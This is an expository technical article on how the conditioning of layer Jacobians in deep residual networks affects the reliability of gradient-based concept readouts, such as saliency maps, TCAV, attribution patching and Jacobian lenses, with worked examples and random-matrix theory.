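# Jacobian conditioning and the reliability of gradient-based concept readouts in deep residual networks

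## What is a gradient-based concept readout?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of layers, and ends with a score for every word it could produce next. The intermediate numbers, called activations, hold what the model has computed so far, but they are not labeled with what they represent. A concept readout is any procedure that takes an activation and returns a score for something a person can name, such as "stripes" or the vocabulary word "soccer". The readout is gradient-based if it uses derivatives, which measure how much some later quantity would change if the activation changed slightly.

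Interpretability researchers use gradient-based concept readouts to find out what a model is computing when its output does not show it. These readouts are attractive because derivatives take little compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They recommend attribution methods, which include the gradient-based ones, for triage, debugging and a first audit, but consider them insufficient on their own for explaining an internal computation. The reliability of a gradient-based readout depends partly on the computation between the activation and the output.

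### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector of fixed length, the residual stream. That length is 4,096 numbers in the Llama and OLMo models examined in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), and 2,560 in the Gemma model. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back:

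hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the vector that enters layer k, and Fₖ is the layer's own computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, Fₖ consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. The bare hₖ on the right-hand side is the residual connection, or skip connection. It makes each layer add to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

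Before each update, the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size so that the input to Fₖ does not grow with the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary word. The dot product of a word's row with this final normalised vector is the word's score, or logit.

Interpretability papers often leave normalisation out of the equations, as Barez and colleagues do, on the grounds that for a fixed input it is close to a plain rescaling. This is fine for adding up what each layer contributed, but less safe for derivatives, because the scale factor depends on the vector. Lengthening a vector without changing its direction leaves its normalised version the same, so it has no effect on Fₖ. *Chaos in reason* (2026) states that normalisation therefore removes the part of a perturbation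 that points along the vector, and only the skip connection carries that part forward.

### The Jacobian as a product

Suppose someone nudges the stream at layer ℓ by a small vector δ. To a first approximation the final vector moves by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian: the matrix of first derivatives of every number in the final vector with respect to every number at layer ℓ. By the chain rule, J is a product with one factor for each layer that the nudge has to cross. If n layers remain, numbered from 1 upward,

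J = Jₙ ⋯ J₂ J₁, with Jₖ = I + Aₖ

where I is the identity matrix, contributed by the skip connection, and Aₖ is the matrix of derivatives of Fₖ. Each layer therefore passes the nudge on unchanged and adds a correction.

Multiplying out two layers gives I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁. Each term corresponds to one route a nudge can take, either past both layers, through the first alone, through the second alone, or through both in turn. With n layers there are 2ⁿ routes. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) similarly write the derivative of a network as a sum over all paths of the product of the weights and slopes along each one. A gradient readout returns only the sum over all routes.

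With attention, a small change at one position can affect the final vector at that position and at every later one, so each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The product formula is exact when h stands for all positions stacked together, and the Jacobian between two positions is then one block of the large matrix.

Researchers can compute these matrices exactly, but doing so takes a lot of computation. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computed 1,000 single-layer Jacobians at each of 32 layers, feeding each layer one token in isolation, which leaves out interactions between positions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 matrices for each of four open models, each spanning the middle block to the last.

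### Singular values, condition number and effective rank

A matrix can stretch vectors in some directions and shrink them in others. For example, the Jacobian with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) doubles a nudge along x and halves a nudge along y, so it turns a circle of unit nudges into an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. The factors 2 and 0.5 are its singular values. Every matrix has singular values, although the directions it stretches are usually not the coordinate axes. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 4 here. The identity matrix has condition number 1.

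Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix transmits with appreciable strength. One common formula divides the square of the sum of the squared singular values by the sum of their fourth powers. This gives 2 for the identity in two dimensions. For the example it gives 18.06 / 16.06, or about 1.12, because nearly all the transmitted strength lies along x, even though both directions survive.

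The identity in each factor does not guarantee good conditioning. The example is the identity plus a correction with entries +1 and −0.5 on the diagonal. Eigenvalues can also be a poor guide to singular values. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but its singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62. *Chaos in reason* explains that adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by exactly 1 but has no such fixed effect on singular values, because the effect depends on whether the correction acts in the direction of the nudge or against it.

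### The pulled-back direction

Now choose something to measure at the output. If the score is u · h_final for some output direction u, a nudge δ at layer ℓ changes it by u · (Jδ). The same number equals (Jᵀu) · δ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The vector

g = Jᵀu

is the pulled-back direction. It lives at layer ℓ, and among all nudges of a given small size, the one along g raises the score most. In the two-by-two example, u = (1, 1) pulls back to g = (2, 0.5), so a score that weighted x and y equally at the output leans heavily towards x one layer earlier.

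For a word's logit, u is essentially the word's row of the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. *J-Comm* (2026), in which language models communicate through their activations, gives the averaged version as the transposed mean Jacobian times the learned gain of the final normalisation times the word's unembedding vector. For a more complicated score, such as a probability, u is the gradient of that score with respect to the final vector.

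This readout takes little compute because it doesn't require building J in full. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes* that computing the full matrix takes as many backward passes as the residual stream has dimensions, whereas computing g takes only one.

### The family of readouts

Input saliency is the oldest use of g. It pulls the direction back to the input and treats the size of each entry as the importance of that pixel or token. Liu and colleagues do this for language models by computing the length of g at each input token. To first order, this length is the largest change in the score that a unit-size change at that token could cause.

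Gradient times activation is the product g · h, where h is the actual activation. At the input, it is usually called gradient × input. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product estimates a contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one returning 1.05 per unit invested and the other 10. The gradient is larger for the second, but if someone put 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the first returned 105 and the second 50. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

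Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept from outside the network by collecting examples of it, such as pictures of striped things. They train a linear classifier to separate these from random pictures by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and represents "striped". Their method, TCAV, then computes the directional derivative g · v, with u chosen as the output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. To filter out meaningless concepts, they retrain v many times, typically 500, against different random pictures and test whether the scores differ consistently from one half.

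Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, an experiment that inserts an activation from one run of the model into another, without running the experiment. In the standard example, John gives away a bag in one prompt and Mary does in the other, and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates a patch's effect on the score as g · (h_clean − h_corrupted), where g is the gradient of the score in the corrupted run, which receives the insertion. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every possible patch. For attention heads in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation roughly 30,000-fold.

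Lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In the notation above, it sets J = I, so a word's direction is the same at every depth. This works tolerably near the end of a network but often badly in earlier layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token. Their tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead uses the Jacobian averaged over many texts and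 positions.

A lens uses nearly the same arithmetic as a saliency map. Up to normalisation, the Jacobian lens scores a word by multiplying the activation h by the mean Jacobian and then by the word's row u. This equals g · h, the gradient times the activation, with g averaged over many contexts. The tuned lens is the only member of the family that uses a fitted matrix in place of the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues object that fitting to the final output makes the tuned lens correlational, and report that it tends to show the answer while the model is still computing unspoken intermediate steps.

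TCAV gets its concept vector from labelled examples, so an error in g makes only the estimate of how the concept affects the output inaccurate. A Jacobian lens uses g itself as the concept's direction, so if g is wrong, the label is wrong too.

### Stability and faithfulness

A readout is stable if it changes little when the input, the sample or the method's settings change slightly. It is faithful if it agrees with the actual effect of changing the activation. Barez and colleagues evaluate the two separately. They measure stability by agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases, and faithfulness by how well the scores match the measured effects of interventions.

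A readout can be stable without being faithful. Suppose the rest of the network has the Jacobian with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the y coordinate at layer ℓ records whether the text is in French. A classifier trained on activations (a probe) can recover this from y perfectly, for every paraphrase and every random seed. But a small change to y does nothing to the output, so the readout is perfectly stable but unfaithful as an account of what drives the output. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in real networks, where activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A readout can also be faithful but unstable, since a derivative can be exactly right at one input and quite different at a neighbouring one.

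Faithfulness also depends on the size of the change. A derivative is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Nanda finds the linear estimate decent for small pieces, such as one attention head's output, but bad for a whole residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two classes of cases in which attribution patching fails. High sensitivity also doesn't establish that a concept mattered to the decision. *Best of both worlds* (2021) makes this criticism of TCAV, whose derivative measures only how well the gradient lines up with the concept vector.

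Still, gradients through an entire network can pass a causal test. Liu and colleagues blanked out the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of input tokens that their method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell. On six models and two datasets, their scores matched or beat integrated gradients and gradient × input. Oddly, the versions that ignored the correct word when choosing u did at least as well as the version that used it. One possible reason is that ranking tokens depends more on the overall size of each token's Jacobian than on the direction pulled back through it. If so, success at ranking tokens is weak evidence of success at naming concepts, because naming depends on the direction.

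### The effect of depth

A readout two layers from the end uses a product of two matrices, and one near the input of an 80-layer model uses a product of about 80. If every layer were the two-by-two example above, ten of them would stretch x by 1,024 and shrink y by the same factor, giving a condition number of about a million and an effective rank indistinguishable from 1. But if every other layer stretched y and shrank x instead, the product of the ten layers would be exactly the identity. Conditioning therefore depends on the size of the corrections and how they line up from one layer to the next, as well as on the number of layers.

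Gurnee and colleagues report that Jacobian-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, where the product of layer Jacobians is longest. The model has also done the least computation by that point, so there may be few concepts to read. It is unclear how much of the noise comes from the length of the product.

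## How can a badly conditioned Jacobian spoil a readout?

A Jacobian can spoil a readout through its scale (its overall size), its spread (how unevenly it stretches different directions) or its variation (how much it changes from one input to the next). The condition number measures only spread.

Scale, spread and variation across inputs can each be extreme on their own. A thousand times the identity matrix has a large scale but a condition number of 1. A network built only from linear layers has the same Jacobian at every input, so it has no variation, even if its condition number is a million. The map that sends (x, y) to (x² − y², 2xy) has variation without spread. At every point one unit from the origin, both singular values of its Jacobian equal 2, so its condition number is 1. Yet the output direction (1, 0) pulls back to (2, 0) at the point (1, 0), to (0, −2) at (0, 1), and to (−2,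 0) at (−1, 0), so a direction read at one of these points can't be used at the others.

In real networks, the Jacobian also varies between inputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers must usually recompute it at every input because the network is nonlinear. This variation determines how fast the gradients of nearby inputs decorrelate and whether averaging over many inputs cancels the signal, neither of which can be inferred from the condition number at one input.

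### Scale cancels in a ranking

In the Jacobian lens as formulated in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), normalisation comes after the mean Jacobian. If the Jacobian becomes ten times larger, normalisation removes the factor. Even without normalisation, every word's score would grow tenfold and their order would stay the same. Gradients that explode or vanish uniformly therefore do not change the ranking, as long as the numbers stay within the computer's range.

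When a readout includes a constant term, the Jacobian's scale can change which word ranks first. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated how a model gets from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an object such as "trumpet" with the formula βWs + b. Here s is the activation at the subject, W is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples, b is a constant vector and β is an adjustable scale. In GPT-J, an open language model, the formula's top word matched the model's own 43 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 59 per cent at β = 2.25, averaged over relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain that without the extra scale the constant dominates, and the formula returns much the same object for every subject. Their own lens omits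 the constant, so it doesn't need β.

Scale also matters to anyone who compares raw gradient lengths between layers, or who wants to predict how far a score will move.

### Spread merges concepts

No single factor can correct spread. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies x by κ and leaves y alone, so that its condition number is κ. Let two words have the output directions u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, which are orthogonal and lie symmetrically between the axes. They pull back to

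g₁ = (κ, 1)/√2 and g₂ = (κ, −1)/√2

Their dot product is (κ² − 1)/2, and each has squared length (κ² + 1)/2. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

cos θ = (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1)

The cosine similarity between the two pulled-back directions is 0 at κ = 1, 0.6 at κ = 2, 0.98 at κ = 10 and 0.9998 at κ = 100. At κ = 100 they are about 1.1 degrees apart, although they were at right angles at the output.

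The symmetric placement is the worst case. If the two words had pointed along the axes, their pulled-back directions would have stayed orthogonal at any κ. A large condition number therefore means that concepts can merge, not that any particular pair has.

The damage depends on how the researcher uses the directions. Suppose u₁ belongs to "Paris" and u₂ to "Rome". At κ = 100, a nudge along g₁ to raise "Paris" raises "Rome" by 99.98 per cent as much, and deleting the g₁ component from the activation deletes nearly all of g₂ too. Ranking the words by score is more reliable. For an activation (x, y), the two scores are (κx + y)/√2 and (κx − y)/√2, and their difference, √2·y, does not depend on κ. With exact arithmetic, the right word therefore ranks first however bad the conditioning is. But the margin becomes small relative to the scores. For the activation (1, 1) at κ = 100, the scores are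 about 71.4 and 70.0, so separate errors of 1 per cent in each can make them equal.

All of this depends on how we measure length. A change of coordinates that multiplies x by κ in the earlier layer would make the Jacobian the identity and the two directions orthogonal again, while leaving every score g · h unchanged. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) defend ordinary Euclidean length for the residual stream because layers add to the stream and normalisation uses Euclidean length. They describe their tests of other measures as preliminary. Their argument seems a fair reason to take condition numbers seriously, even though these numbers depend on the coordinates.

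### How far errors can grow

Suppose the output direction is slightly wrong, because of rounding or because someone approximated the final normalisation. Instead of u the calculation uses u + e. The resulting error at layer ℓ is Jᵀe, whose length is at most σ_max‖e‖, where σ_max is the largest singular value. The correct vector Jᵀu has length at least σ_min‖u‖, where σ_min is the smallest. Dividing one by the other gives

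‖Jᵀe‖ / ‖Jᵀu‖ ≤ κ · ‖e‖ / ‖u‖

A relative error can thus grow by a factor of up to the condition number, reaching that limit when u lies along the weakest direction and e along the strongest. In the example with κ = 100, suppose u = (0, 1) and e = (0.01, 0). The correct direction is (0, 1), but the calculation returns (1, 1). The error has grown from 1 per cent to 100 per cent and turned the direction by 45 degrees.

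Most errors grow much less, because both alignments rarely occur together. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition number that depends on the point, equal to the size of the Jacobian times the length of the input divided by the length of the output. For the step from u to Jᵀu, this is σ_max‖u‖/‖Jᵀu‖. It equals κ if u lies along the weakest direction, 1 if u lies along the strongest, and about 1.41 if u lies halfway between them and κ = 100. Even this last figure assumes the most damaging e. If u and e both point in random directions, the Jacobian stretches them by similar amounts, so the relative error typically stays about the same.

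Telling merged concepts apart is close to the worst case because the contrast u₁ − u₂ points exactly along the weak axis. An error that barely affects the reading of either word can therefore exceed the difference between them. Rounding to BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, introduces a relative error of up to 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 per cent, in each number, by the formula Budzinskiy and colleagues use. At κ = 100, that could become an error of 39 per cent in the contrast. Errors in the Jacobian, for example from averaging over too few texts, have a similar effect. At this κ, an error equal to 1 per cent of the largest singular value is as large as the smallest singular value.

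Small singular values do far more damage when a method inverts the Jacobian. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by trying to make GPT-J predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. They multiplied the desired change in the output by the inverse of W to find the edit to the subject's activation. Inversion divides each component by its singular value, so the components with the smallest singular values, which are mostly noise, dominate the edit. Keeping only the largest singular values fixed the problem. The edits improved as the number kept rose to 256 and got worse beyond that, while the accuracy of the forward readout stayed stable. A forward readout multiplies by the small singular values, which suppresses noise in those directions.

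### Unstable singular vectors

Some methods use the Jacobian's singular vectors instead of pulling back a chosen word. Mackey and colleagues, for instance, estimate which directions activations can take by keeping the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian from the input embeddings to a given layer. The stability of these vectors depends on the gaps between neighbouring singular values, which the condition number doesn't measure.

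Wedin's theorem gives the limit. In the form that appears in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), if an error E changes J to J + E, the space spanned by the leading r singular vectors moves by

distance ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁)

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the error. For small movements, the distance is roughly an angle in radians. The bound holds when ‖E‖ is less than about 0.29 times the gap. In words, the leading directions are dependable only if the error is small compared with the drop from the last singular value kept to the first one discarded.

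The book illustrates the danger with a two-by-two diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Its leading direction is (1, 0). The matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1) differs from it by at most ε in each entry, but its leading direction is (1, 1)/√2. The direction turns by 45 degrees however small ε is, because the first matrix's singular values differ by only 2ε.

Wedin's bound covers the most damaging error of a given size, and random errors usually do less damage. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that the classical bound can become loose or even vacuous for random noise, and derives a sharper one for low-rank matrices. The classical bound divides the size of the noise, ‖E‖, by the gap. The sharper bound replaces ‖E‖ with the square root of the sum of the rank and the logarithm of the matrix dimensions. For a matrix of rank 10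 with 4,096 rows and columns, and noise of about one unit in each entry, that square root is about 4.4, while ‖E‖ is about 128. This comparison leaves out constants and a further term, the size of the noise divided by the singular value.

Even a well-conditioned Jacobian can have unstable singular vectors. The identity matrix, for example, has a condition number of 1, but its singular values are all equal, so any orthonormal basis can serve as its singular vectors. In contrast, replacing J with J + E moves a pulled-back direction Jᵀu by at most ‖E‖‖u‖, however small the gaps between singular values are. Wedin's theorem therefore gives reason to doubt methods that interpret individual singular vectors, or that cut off the list where the singular values don't drop clearly, but not saliency maps or the Jacobian lens.

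### When the change is too large for a derivative

A readout can use the exact Jacobian, free of any error, and still mispredict an experiment. Removing a concept means subtracting its whole component from the activation, which is a finite change, often a big one. If M(h) is the score, then

M(h + δ) − M(h) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as h moves. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian changes along the path from h to h + δ. They then define a reliability score, ½|δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|. When it is far below 1, the linear estimate is accurate. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the estimate may even have the wrong sign.

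Saturation is a simple example. If a concept has strength a = 3 and the score is 1 − e⁻ᵃ, removing the concept lowers the score by 0.95. The derivative at a = 3 is only about 0.05, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.15, and a researcher relying on it would conclude that the concept hardly matters. The reliability score is 1.5, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall only to 0.37, because the remaining terms are also large. For such cases, Zhang and Wang split the change into steps and apply the second-order formula afresh at each one. With three steps, the predicted fall in this example is 0.83. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent.

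Zhang and Wang found that properties of the component under study, such as the curvature of a neuron's activation function, do not predict these failures, because the relevant curvature comes from the whole downstream network. In three model families, this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the local value made them worse than no correction.

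Curvature and conditioning are separate properties. A linear network has no curvature at any condition number, and the map (x² − y², 2xy) is curved even though its condition number is 1. But they can compound each other. If the Jacobian shrinks changes in the direction of δ, g · δ is small, and the same curvature gives a worse reliability score. Linear estimates should therefore be least reliable for changes that the Jacobian shrinks most.

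When a derivative mispredicts a finite change, the error is sometimes mainly in the size of the change. Hernandez and colleagues compared the real change in GPT-J's output between pairs of subjects with the change that W predicts. For the four relations they list, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times larger than predicted. A single multiplier for the whole model corrected much of this error. For other relations, no multiplier helped. When the question was who runs a company, their formula and the other linear methods they tried each matched the model's answer at most 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J answered many of these questions correctly.

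### The case for low rank

The main objection to worrying about conditioning is that a derivative is exact whatever the condition number. If g₁ and g₂ nearly coincide, they accurately describe a network in which almost any small change moves both scores together. A network should also be insensitive to things that don't matter. For example, a spam filter with a single output score has a Jacobian of rank 1, which isn't a defect.

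*Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) proposed training a network so that its features change as little as possible around each training example, while still allowing the network to reconstruct the example. The features then stay sensitive only to directions in which the training data vary, and the number of large singular values in the Jacobian should match the number of those directions. *Representation Learning* (2012) adds that in smooth models the remaining singular values are relatively small rather than exactly zero. One would therefore expect a large condition number in a network that has learned to ignore directions in which the data barely vary.

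Ordinary training seems to have a similar effect. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports that as a convolutional network learned to classify small photographs, its Jacobian aligned with the relatively few directions in which its activations vary. The paper calls the response to all other directions "essentially undefined", because training never exercises it and it depends largely on the random initial weights.

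The Jacobian's condition number covers every direction, including those in which activations never vary. A tiny singular value in one of these unused directions is harmless, but a large one adds a component to g that the model's behaviour on real text does not determine. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can change this part of the Jacobian, and therefore the Jacobian lens's output, without changing what the model does on its data. They also trained a small add-on that erased concepts from the lens while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. The relevant condition number would cover only the directions in which activations vary, but restricting the lens itself to those directions made it substantially worse in their tests.

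Poor conditioning limits how well a gradient-based readout can tell concepts apart and how much noise it can tolerate, even though the local derivative is still correct. This is harmless when the suppressed directions carry nothing of interest. But suppose the difference between "French" and "Spanish" lies along a direction that the later layers shrink a hundredfold relative to others. The gradient correctly shows that this difference has little effect on the output at this input. To find out which language the activation encodes, however, a reader has to tell two nearly identical directions apart, and a small error can reverse the answer.

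Low rank also limits some readouts much more than others. A spam filter needs only one direction. But if a Jacobian had rank 10, the pulled-back directions of every word in the vocabulary would lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and at most ten of them could be mutually orthogonal. A lens meant to distinguish thousands of words needs the later layers to preserve far more than ten directions.

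## What does theory predict for deep networks without skip connections?

Theorists know most about Jacobian products in networks that have random weights and no skip connections. In such a network, each layer replaces the vector it receives instead of adding to it:

hₖ₊₁ = Wₖ φ(hₖ) + bₖ

Here Wₖ is a square matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of constants called biases, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The layer's Jacobian is Jₖ = WₖDₖ, where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of φ at each entry of hₖ. This Jacobian has no identity term, so a nudge can reach the output only through the weights.

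The theory was meant to explain why some deep networks learn quickly and others hardly learn at all. Random weights suit that purpose because training starts from them. The results are also relevant to gradient readouts, which multiply by the same Jacobians that training uses.

### The size of the activations

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, assume that each weight is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer. The biases have variance σ_b². Each entry of hₖ₊₁ is then a sum of N uncorrelated terms plus a bias, so in a very wide layer the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their variance q is all that remains to calculate:

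qₖ₊₁ = σ_w² · E[φ(√qₖ z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it.

With ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the average is qₖ/2. If σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.5, a variance of 3 becomes 2, then 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching 1. This limit is the fixed point q*, the variance that another layer leaves unchanged. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, Poole and colleagues found that the variance often settles within four layers. Theorists therefore usually treat the variance as q* at every layer of a deep network.

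### The growth of a nudge

Now add a small nudge δ to hₖ. The layer multiplies each entry of δ by a slope and then mixes the entries with random weights. Each entry of the result has an average square of σ_w²/N times the squared length of Dₖδ, and adding up N such entries cancels the N. If δ points in a random direction, its squared length therefore grows on average by the factor

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* z)²]

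which is the weight variance times the mean squared slope. This is also the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian. The factors of successive layers multiply, so the mean squared singular value across L layers is χᴸ. In the ReLU example the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ = 0.5, and 32 layers reduce the mean squared singular value to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Gradients change by the same factor on the backward pass. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived this by assuming that the backward pass uses fresh random weights, independent of those in the forward pass. In random networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide, they found that gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. For ReLU networks, the independence does not have to be assumed, because Hanin and Nica (2018),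 in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the Jacobian has exactly the same distribution of singular values as a product of random matrices in which independent coin flips decide which units are on.

### Order and chaos

χ also determines what happens to two similar inputs. When χ is below 1, their activations become more alike with every layer until the correlation between them reaches 1. This is the ordered phase, in which gradients vanish. When χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart however similar they were at the start. This is the chaotic phase, in which gradients explode. At the boundary, χ = 1, gradients do neither. For tanh networks the boundary is a curve of possible values of σ_w and σ_b, while for ReLU networks it is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 0.

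The factor χᴸ changes the lengths of a readout's gradients but usually not its ranking of words. A direction pulled back 80 layers from the output is about 45 times as long as the original output direction at χ = 1.1, and about 1/68 as long at χ = 0.9.

The phases also have effects that rescaling cannot undo. Deep in an ordered network, activations are nearly the same for every input, so a readout there should return nearly the same words for every text. In a chaotic network, a small change at an early layer grows quickly, so the range of edits whose effects attribution patching can predict should shrink exponentially with the number of layers after the edit.

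Networks that people manage to train are unlikely to start far into either phase. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on small images, and found that training succeeded only up to about six times a characteristic depth, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs approaches its limit. In the ordered phase this depth is 1/|log χ|, so an 80-layer network there needs a χ of at least about 0.93. Their results with dropout, which switches off random units during training, show that a gradient of the right size isn't sufficient even for training. Near the boundary, dropout leaves gradient size stable but makes the correlation between inputs decay. Even very little dropout reduced the trainable depth to about 100 layers, as expected from the decay in correlation.

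### Why χ = 1 is not enough

χ fixes only the average of the squared singular values. A hundred squared singular values of 1 have the same average as a single 100 with 99 zeros. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, therefore calculated the whole distribution.

The simplest case is a linear network, where φ(x) = x and the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices. If the weights are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, the product is orthogonal too. All its singular values are 1 at any depth, which is perfect dynamical isometry.

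Gaussian matrices with χ = 1 behave very differently. In the limit of infinite width, the squared singular values of a product of L such matrices have mean 1 and variance L, and the largest is

(L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹ / Lᴸ

This is 4 for one layer, about 28.5 for 10 and about 88 for 32. For large L it is roughly 2.72 L, so the strongest direction grows only slowly. The smaller singular values change more. The average must stay at 1, so as a few singular values grow, most of the others must shrink. By Pennington and colleagues' formula for the density, half the singular values of a 32-layer product are below about 0.000015, and only about 18 per cent are above 0.1.

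The effective rank, as defined earlier, is N divided by one plus the variance, or N/(L + 1). At a width of 4,096, it falls to about 372 after 10 layers and 124 after 32. In a random Gaussian network, a lens applied 32 layers back would in effect have to fit its whole vocabulary into about 124 dimensions.

How much this harms the readout depends on which words the readout has to distinguish. Two random output directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Pulling them back through 32 Gaussian layers raises this to about 0.09, so most pairs of words remain easy to distinguish. Among 100,000 words with random output directions, however, the similarity between a given word and its closest match would rise from about 0.08 to about 0.4. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the two words became nearly indistinguishable only because their difference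 lay exactly along the weak axis. Such alignment is rare with random weights because the weak directions are also random, but in a trained network they need not be.

### What free probability contributes

The singular values of a matrix product depend on the factors' singular values and on how the factors line up. When the factors are very large random matrices whose directions are unrelated, free probability, a branch of mathematics, gives the product's singular value distribution from the factors' distributions alone. Each distribution has an S-transform, a function calculated from its moments, and the S-transform of a product is the product of its factors' S-transforms. Pennington and colleagues multiply the S-transforms of all the weight and slope matrices in a deep network, then convert the result back to get the spectrum of the network's Jacobian.

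One consequence is that if every factor in the Jacobian has a mean squared singular value of 1, the variance of the product's squared singular values is the sum of the factors' variances. A square Gaussian matrix contributes 1 and an orthogonal matrix contributes 0. ReLU also contributes 1, because its squared slopes, rescaled to average 1, are 0 half the time and 2 the other half. An orthogonal ReLU network with L layers therefore has variance L, the same as a linear Gaussian network, and a Gaussian ReLU network has variance 2L.

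Using smaller activations can avoid this in a hard tanh network but not in a ReLU network, because ReLU zeroes the negative half of a symmetric distribution whatever its width. Hard tanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips the rest. If p is the fraction of units that are not clipped, each layer adds 1/p − 1 to the variance, and p approaches 1 as the activations get smaller. Choosing p = 1 − 1/L keeps the total over L layers close to 1. With 32 layers, this requires a pre-activation variance q* of about 0.22. Gaussian weights would remove this benefit because they add L to the variance on their own.

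| Network with χ = 1 | Variance of squared singular values | Effective rank at 32 layers, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 4,096 |
| Linear, Gaussian | L | 124 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | L | 124 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 2L | 63 |
| Hard tanh, orthogonal, p = 1 − 1/L | about 1 | about 2,000 |
| Hard tanh, Gaussian, p = 1 − 1/L | about L + 1 | 120 |

Even the orthogonal hard-tanh network has some singular values of exactly zero, because a clipped unit has slope zero. Smooth activation functions do better. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, showed that if the activations shrink suitably as depth increases, the spectrum converges to a fixed shape instead of continuing to spread. For one class of smooth functions with the variance held at 0.25, all singular values lie between about 0.57 and 1.56 in the limit of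 infinite depth, a condition number of about 2.7. The class includes a smoothed version of ReLU, so ReLU's problem comes from its kink at zero. They also proved that orthogonal matrices are the only random weight matrices that give this result.

Readouts from such a network should work well at any depth, because pulled-back directions nearly keep their lengths and angles. But the network achieves this by using each activation function only where it is almost linear, so it is easy to read partly because each layer does little nonlinear computation.

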